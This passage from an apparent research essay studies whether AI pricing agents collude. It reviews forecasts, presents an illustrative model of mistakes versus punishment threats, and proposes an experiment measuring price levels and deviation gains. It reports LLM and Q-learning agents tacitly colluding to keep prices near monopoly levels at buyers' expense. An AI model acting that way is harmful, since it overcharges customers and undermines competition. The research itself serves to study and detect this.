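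None of these cooperation experiments includes anyone in a buyer's position. A model trained to avoid harm might cooperate in the traveller's dilemma but refuse to overcharge customers, as Claude 2.1 refused to set prices in Fish and colleagues' test. Researchers could measure how much this reluctance matters by running the repeated traveller's dilemma with a customer who pays the players' winnings, and telling the models about that customer in only half the games.

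## Forecasting from this evidence

The prediction "more capable agents will collude more" is too vague to test, because it leaves out details that can reverse the answer. When the same Gemini model set both sellers' prices, changing only the interface moved prices from about the monopoly level almost to the competitive level. A forecaster has to specify the market, the number of sellers, which of them adopt the agents, the interface, the time horizon, and whether high prices will become more frequent, arrive sooner or go higher.

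A testable version might be that GPT-5.2's successor will have a higher average Δ than GPT-5.2 over periods 2,501 to 3,000 of the standard duopoly. In each test, one model would set both prices every period and see both sellers' last 100 prices. This forecast is about the level of prices, so it could fail even if a forecast about how quickly prices settle were correct. The sellers in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, for example, settled much sooner than Q-learners but at a lower Δ.

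The time horizon matters most when high prices depend on a mistake. For the Q-learners in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, the time needed to reach the competitive price grows faster than exponentially at high discount factors, so a forecast that high prices will collapse is of little use to buyers without an estimate of when.

### How earlier predictions fared

Predictions about pricing software are older than the experiments. In 2000, the economist Hal Varian suggested that programs might one day match a rival's price cut before any buyer could benefit from it (cited by Calvano and colleagues). Some legal scholars later called collusion between algorithms inevitable. The economist Ulrich Schwalbe disagreed in 2018, calling such collusion "not a particularly relevant competitive concern at present" (quoted by Dorner).

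In a January 2019 version of their Q-learning paper, Calvano and colleagues predicted that if high prices came from a failure to learn the competitive equilibrium, the problem should fade as AI improved, but if algorithms were already colluding, smarter programs would probably make it worse. They thought their experiments had shown real collusion, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso later found both agents playing a best response in only one of 1,024 pairs. The prediction may still be right, but it is now less clear which of the two conditions holds.

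Their later conjecture that more sophisticated algorithms would collude sooner has been more accurate. Deep learning sellers reached partial collusion in 50,000 periods, and GPT-4 agents kept prices high in runs of 300 periods. Neither result shows that prices also rise as algorithms improve. With the same prompt, GPT-5.2 had a lower Δ than GPT-4.

The 2019 paper also suggested that algorithms may be better than people at tacit collusion. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, algorithms colluded better than people when there were two sellers. With three sellers, the algorithms charged more than people did in their first game but slightly less than people did in their third.

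Dorner's 2021 review made a more specific negative forecast. It judged collusion by deep reinforcement learning agents very unlikely within the next few years, for several reasons:

- The agents learned too slowly to train in a live market. One system that played Atari video games at a superhuman level had needed more than 40 years of playing experience.
- Training in a simulation would be cheaper, but agents often coordinated badly with partners that differed even slightly from those they had trained with.
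- Rivals could exploit neural networks by feeding them misleading inputs.
- Most of the field's famous successes, such as Go, were in games where one player's gain is the other's loss, so they gave no practice in cooperation.

The evidence of collusion by such agents still comes from simulations, so the forecast looks right so far for real markets. A 2022 study by Eschenbaum and colleagues, cited by Bichler and colleagues, also supports the concern about unfamiliar partners. In that study, collusion broke down when the agents moved from their training environment to the market.

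But language models removed the obstacle of slow learning less than three years after the review, which is partly why Fish and colleagues chose to study them. This also limits the objection by den Boer and colleagues, who saw "no immediate reason for alarm" in 2022 because Q-learning took too long to collude. They keep that argument in the published version but write that whether autonomous collusion is a potential threat "remains to be seen".

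The sceptics were largely right about the algorithms they studied, but their forecasts are unreliable for AI in general because slow learning was a weakness of particular methods. Forecasts would stay useful for longer if they also covered what should happen to prices once that weakness is gone.

### A model in which the trend reverses

Suppose the average Δ in a self-play market is the sum of two parts. One part comes from mistakes and shrinks as agents become more capable, and the other comes from effective threats and grows. The numbers below are invented for illustration. The last column extends a straight line through the first two averages.

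| Capability level | Part from mistakes | Part from threats | Average Δ | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | – |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 | – |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

Δ falls by 0.15 from level 1 to level 2 and then rises, so a forecaster who has tested only those two levels would wrongly expect it to keep falling. If both sellers in the standard duopoly charge the same steady price, the forecast Δ for level 4 corresponds to a price of 1.49 and the actual Δ to a price of 1.68.

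The trend reverses because the agents have fewer mistakes left to correct. Between levels 1 and 2, fewer mistakes lower Δ by 0.25 and better threats raise it by 0.10. Between levels 2 and 3, fewer mistakes lower it by only 0.15 and better threats raise it by 0.25.

Researchers can add the two parts if they sort markets by whether the sellers are in equilibrium. At level 3, for example, mistakes might produce a Δ of 0.5 in 20 percent of markets and threats might produce a Δ of 0.7 in 50 percent, with the rest competitive. Mistakes then contribute 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 to the average Δ, and threats contribute 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35.

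The evidence for the shrinking part is better than the evidence for the growing part. Counterfactual learning, for example, corrected mistakes in both pricing and auctions. The main support for the growing part is den Boer and colleagues' finding that Q-learners reached collusive equilibria more often when they explored for longer. That study tested one algorithm in a game with two prices. Threats could also stop working at higher levels of capability if better planners find profitable ways around punishments that deter simpler agents. The model also leaves out interface and disposition, which have so far explained more of the differences between language-model agents than capability has.

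### Measurements that separate the parts

The average Δ is nearly the same at levels 1 and 3, but the next upgrade lowers prices in one case and raises them in the other. Further tests could show which case a forecaster is looking at:

| Test | If mistakes keep the price high | If threats keep it high |
|---|---|---|
| Find the best deviation from an agent's strategy | it is profitable | it is unprofitable |
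| Make the agents value only today's profit | the price can stay high | the price falls |
| Tell the agents what every price would have earned | the price falls | the price can stay high |
| Let the market run much longer | the price tends to fall | the price can stay high |

The deviation gain is the most direct of these measures, and researchers could estimate it for a language model by adapting Fish and colleagues' implantation method. They could return a finished run to an earlier period and make one seller undercut for one period, for five periods or for the rest of the run, replaying each plan several times. If a plan reliably earns more than the seller's own strategy, the sellers were not in equilibrium, and the difference is a minimum estimate of the deviation gain. If no plan does, an untested one might still earn more.

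A forecaster who tracks both Δ and the deviation gain could get an early warning. If Δ stays level from one model to the next while the deviation gain shrinks, threats may be replacing mistakes, and further upgrades could raise prices.

### Who adopts the agents, and from whom

Laboratory results apply to real buyers only if firms use similar agents. Bichler and colleagues see little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in actual pricing, and den Boer and colleagues argue that a firm would earn more with another rule. Firms have more reason to adopt language models, which need no long training period and earned most of the profit against ordinary learners in the Munich experiments. Fish and colleagues note that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and other large airlines have begun to use generative AI for pricing. Some managers may still hesitate because of algorithm aversion, a theme of the experiment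 in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025).

Wider adoption can increase the harm even if the agents don't improve. Suppose each seller adopts an agent independently with the same probability. Both sellers would then use agents in 9 percent of two-seller markets at 30 percent adoption, and in 36 percent at 60 percent adoption. Doubling adoption therefore quadruples the number of markets that resemble a laboratory duopoly.

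Self-play results apply to even fewer markets. If three vendors supply 50, 30 and 20 percent of adopters, two adopters have the same vendor 38 percent of the time. If 60 percent of sellers are adopters, both sellers use the same vendor in about 14 percent of all two-seller markets. The share would be higher if competing firms tend to make similar choices.

A common vendor could also coordinate its customers deliberately, which self-play experiments don't test. Calvano and colleagues cite evidence from Decarolis and Rovigatti that this happened in Google's advertising auctions. In 2021, Dorner thought such arrangements might already justify new laws, despite doubting that independent algorithms would collude.

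*Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) models a shared algorithm that measures demand and discloses information to sellers so as to maximise their collusive profit. The most profitable policy is to disclose demand exactly when it is below some threshold, and otherwise to disclose only that it is above the threshold. Sellers then charge the same price across a range of demand levels, and at some of those levels the price is above the monopoly price. Making the algorithm more accurate harms buyers whenever the same improvement would harm them under a monopolist.

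### New sellers and buyers' own agents

High prices can attract new sellers, which makes collusion harder. In the 2020 Q-learning experiments, Δ fell from 0.85 to below 0.60 when a third seller entered and left the market at random. But a new seller may collude too. Three patient DeepSeek agents in Keppo and colleagues' experiment settled at the monopoly price, so a new seller with the same pricing tool might not bring prices down.

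A buyer's agent that compares every offer makes the buyer more willing to switch sellers, which corresponds to a lower μ in the standard duopoly. If μ falls from 0.25 to 0.10, the competitive price drops from 1.47 to 1.20, but the monopoly price drops only from 1.92 to 1.87. The discount factor needed to sustain the monopoly price with a grim trigger stays at about 0.4. Comparison shopping therefore helps buyers a lot if the sellers compete but very little if they collude. The 2020 Q-learners still had a Δ above 0.77 when their products were identical.

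Agents that ask sellers for private quotes could do more to prevent collusion, because a rival can't punish a price cut it doesn't see. In the two-price game, if the rival notices only one undercut in a hundred, the discount factor needed to sustain collusion with a grim trigger rises from 0.21 to 0.96. Sellers that change prices every few minutes could still be patient enough to meet that threshold, but sellers that change prices less often might not be.

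### Markups at firms that use AI pricing

In *The rise of AI pricing*, Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for effects across the US economy. They counted a job advertisement as an AI pricing job if it asked for AI skills and mentioned pricing. The share of such jobs among all pricing jobs rose from 0.12 percent in 2010 to 1.34 percent in early 2024. They then compared how listed firms grew between 2010 and 2023. A firm's markup grew by an extra 0.259 percent over that period for each additional percentage point of AI jobs in its pricing advertisements.

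The markup here is sales divided by the cost of the goods sold. If a firm's AI share rose by ten points, its markup would grow by an extra 2.6 percent, so a product that costs 1.00 and used to sell for 1.50 would sell for 1.54.

This is weak evidence of collusion. Adams and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of a monopolist that uses AI to learn about demand, which involves no collusion. The link was also significant only for the middle third of firms by size, where each point was associated with 1.19 percent more markup growth. The job data miss firms that rent their pricing software from a vendor, so they leave out many cases where shared software could matter. They may also include firms that don't use AI for their own prices. The Kansas City Fed lists the consultancy Deloitte as the top advertiser of these jobs, and some of its hires may work on clients' prices.

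Highfill and Samuels, in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, found that greater use of AI was associated with lower prices for purchasers, partly because of lower labour and material costs. Prices can fall even when markups rise. If AI reduces the cost in the example from 1.00 to 0.95 while the markup grows by 2.6 percent, the price falls from 1.50 to 1.46, which is still more than the 1.43 buyers would pay if the markup had stayed the same. Anyone forecasting harm to buyers therefore has to state which price they are using for comparison.

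### An experiment that would settle more

The most useful next experiment would vary capability and keep almost everything else the same. Researchers could run three sizes of one model family at three levels of reasoning effort, giving all nine versions the same prompt, price history and decision schedule. Each version would first set prices alone, as in Fish and colleagues' monopoly test, to show whether it can find a profitable price.

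Two copies of each version would then compete in the standard duopoly for 3,000 periods, long enough to see whether early high prices last. Half the runs would start with a history of competitive prices and half with a history of monopoly prices. Varying the starting history would show whether stronger models are better at reaching high prices or only at maintaining them, and would reduce the influence of a model's habitual opening price. Researchers would report the deviation gain for every run, measured with the replay method above.

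The number of runs depends on how much Δ varies between them. Suppose its standard deviation is 0.3, and researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between true averages of 0.5 and 0.7 at the usual 5 percent significance level. Each version then needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.3² / 0.2² ≈ 35.3

runs, or 36 after rounding up. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. A run counts as one observation however long it lasts, because the prices within it depend on each other. Nine versions would need 324 runs and just under two million pricing decisions, before any replays.

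With the same spread, Fish and colleagues' 21 runs per prompt could reliably detect a difference of about 0.26. The Munich team's five runs per interface could detect only differences above about 0.5, which included their largest effect but not smaller ones.

The standard deviation could also be larger than 0.3. If half the markets are competitive and half have a Δ of 0.8, it is 0.4 and each version needs 63 runs. Telling apart a 50 percent and a 70 percent share of markets with high prices would take more, about 90 runs per version.

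Nine versions also allow 36 pairwise comparisons, some of which would probably look significant by chance. Researchers could avoid this by deciding in advance to test only two trends, one across model sizes and one across levels of reasoning effort.

If Δ and the deviation gain both fell as the models improved, better agents would be correcting mistakes. If Δ rose while the deviation gain shrank towards zero, they would be getting better at colluding. If Δ changed with model size but was unrelated to how well each version set prices alone, disposition would be the more likely explanation. Researchers could check this by repeating the experiment with another developer's models.
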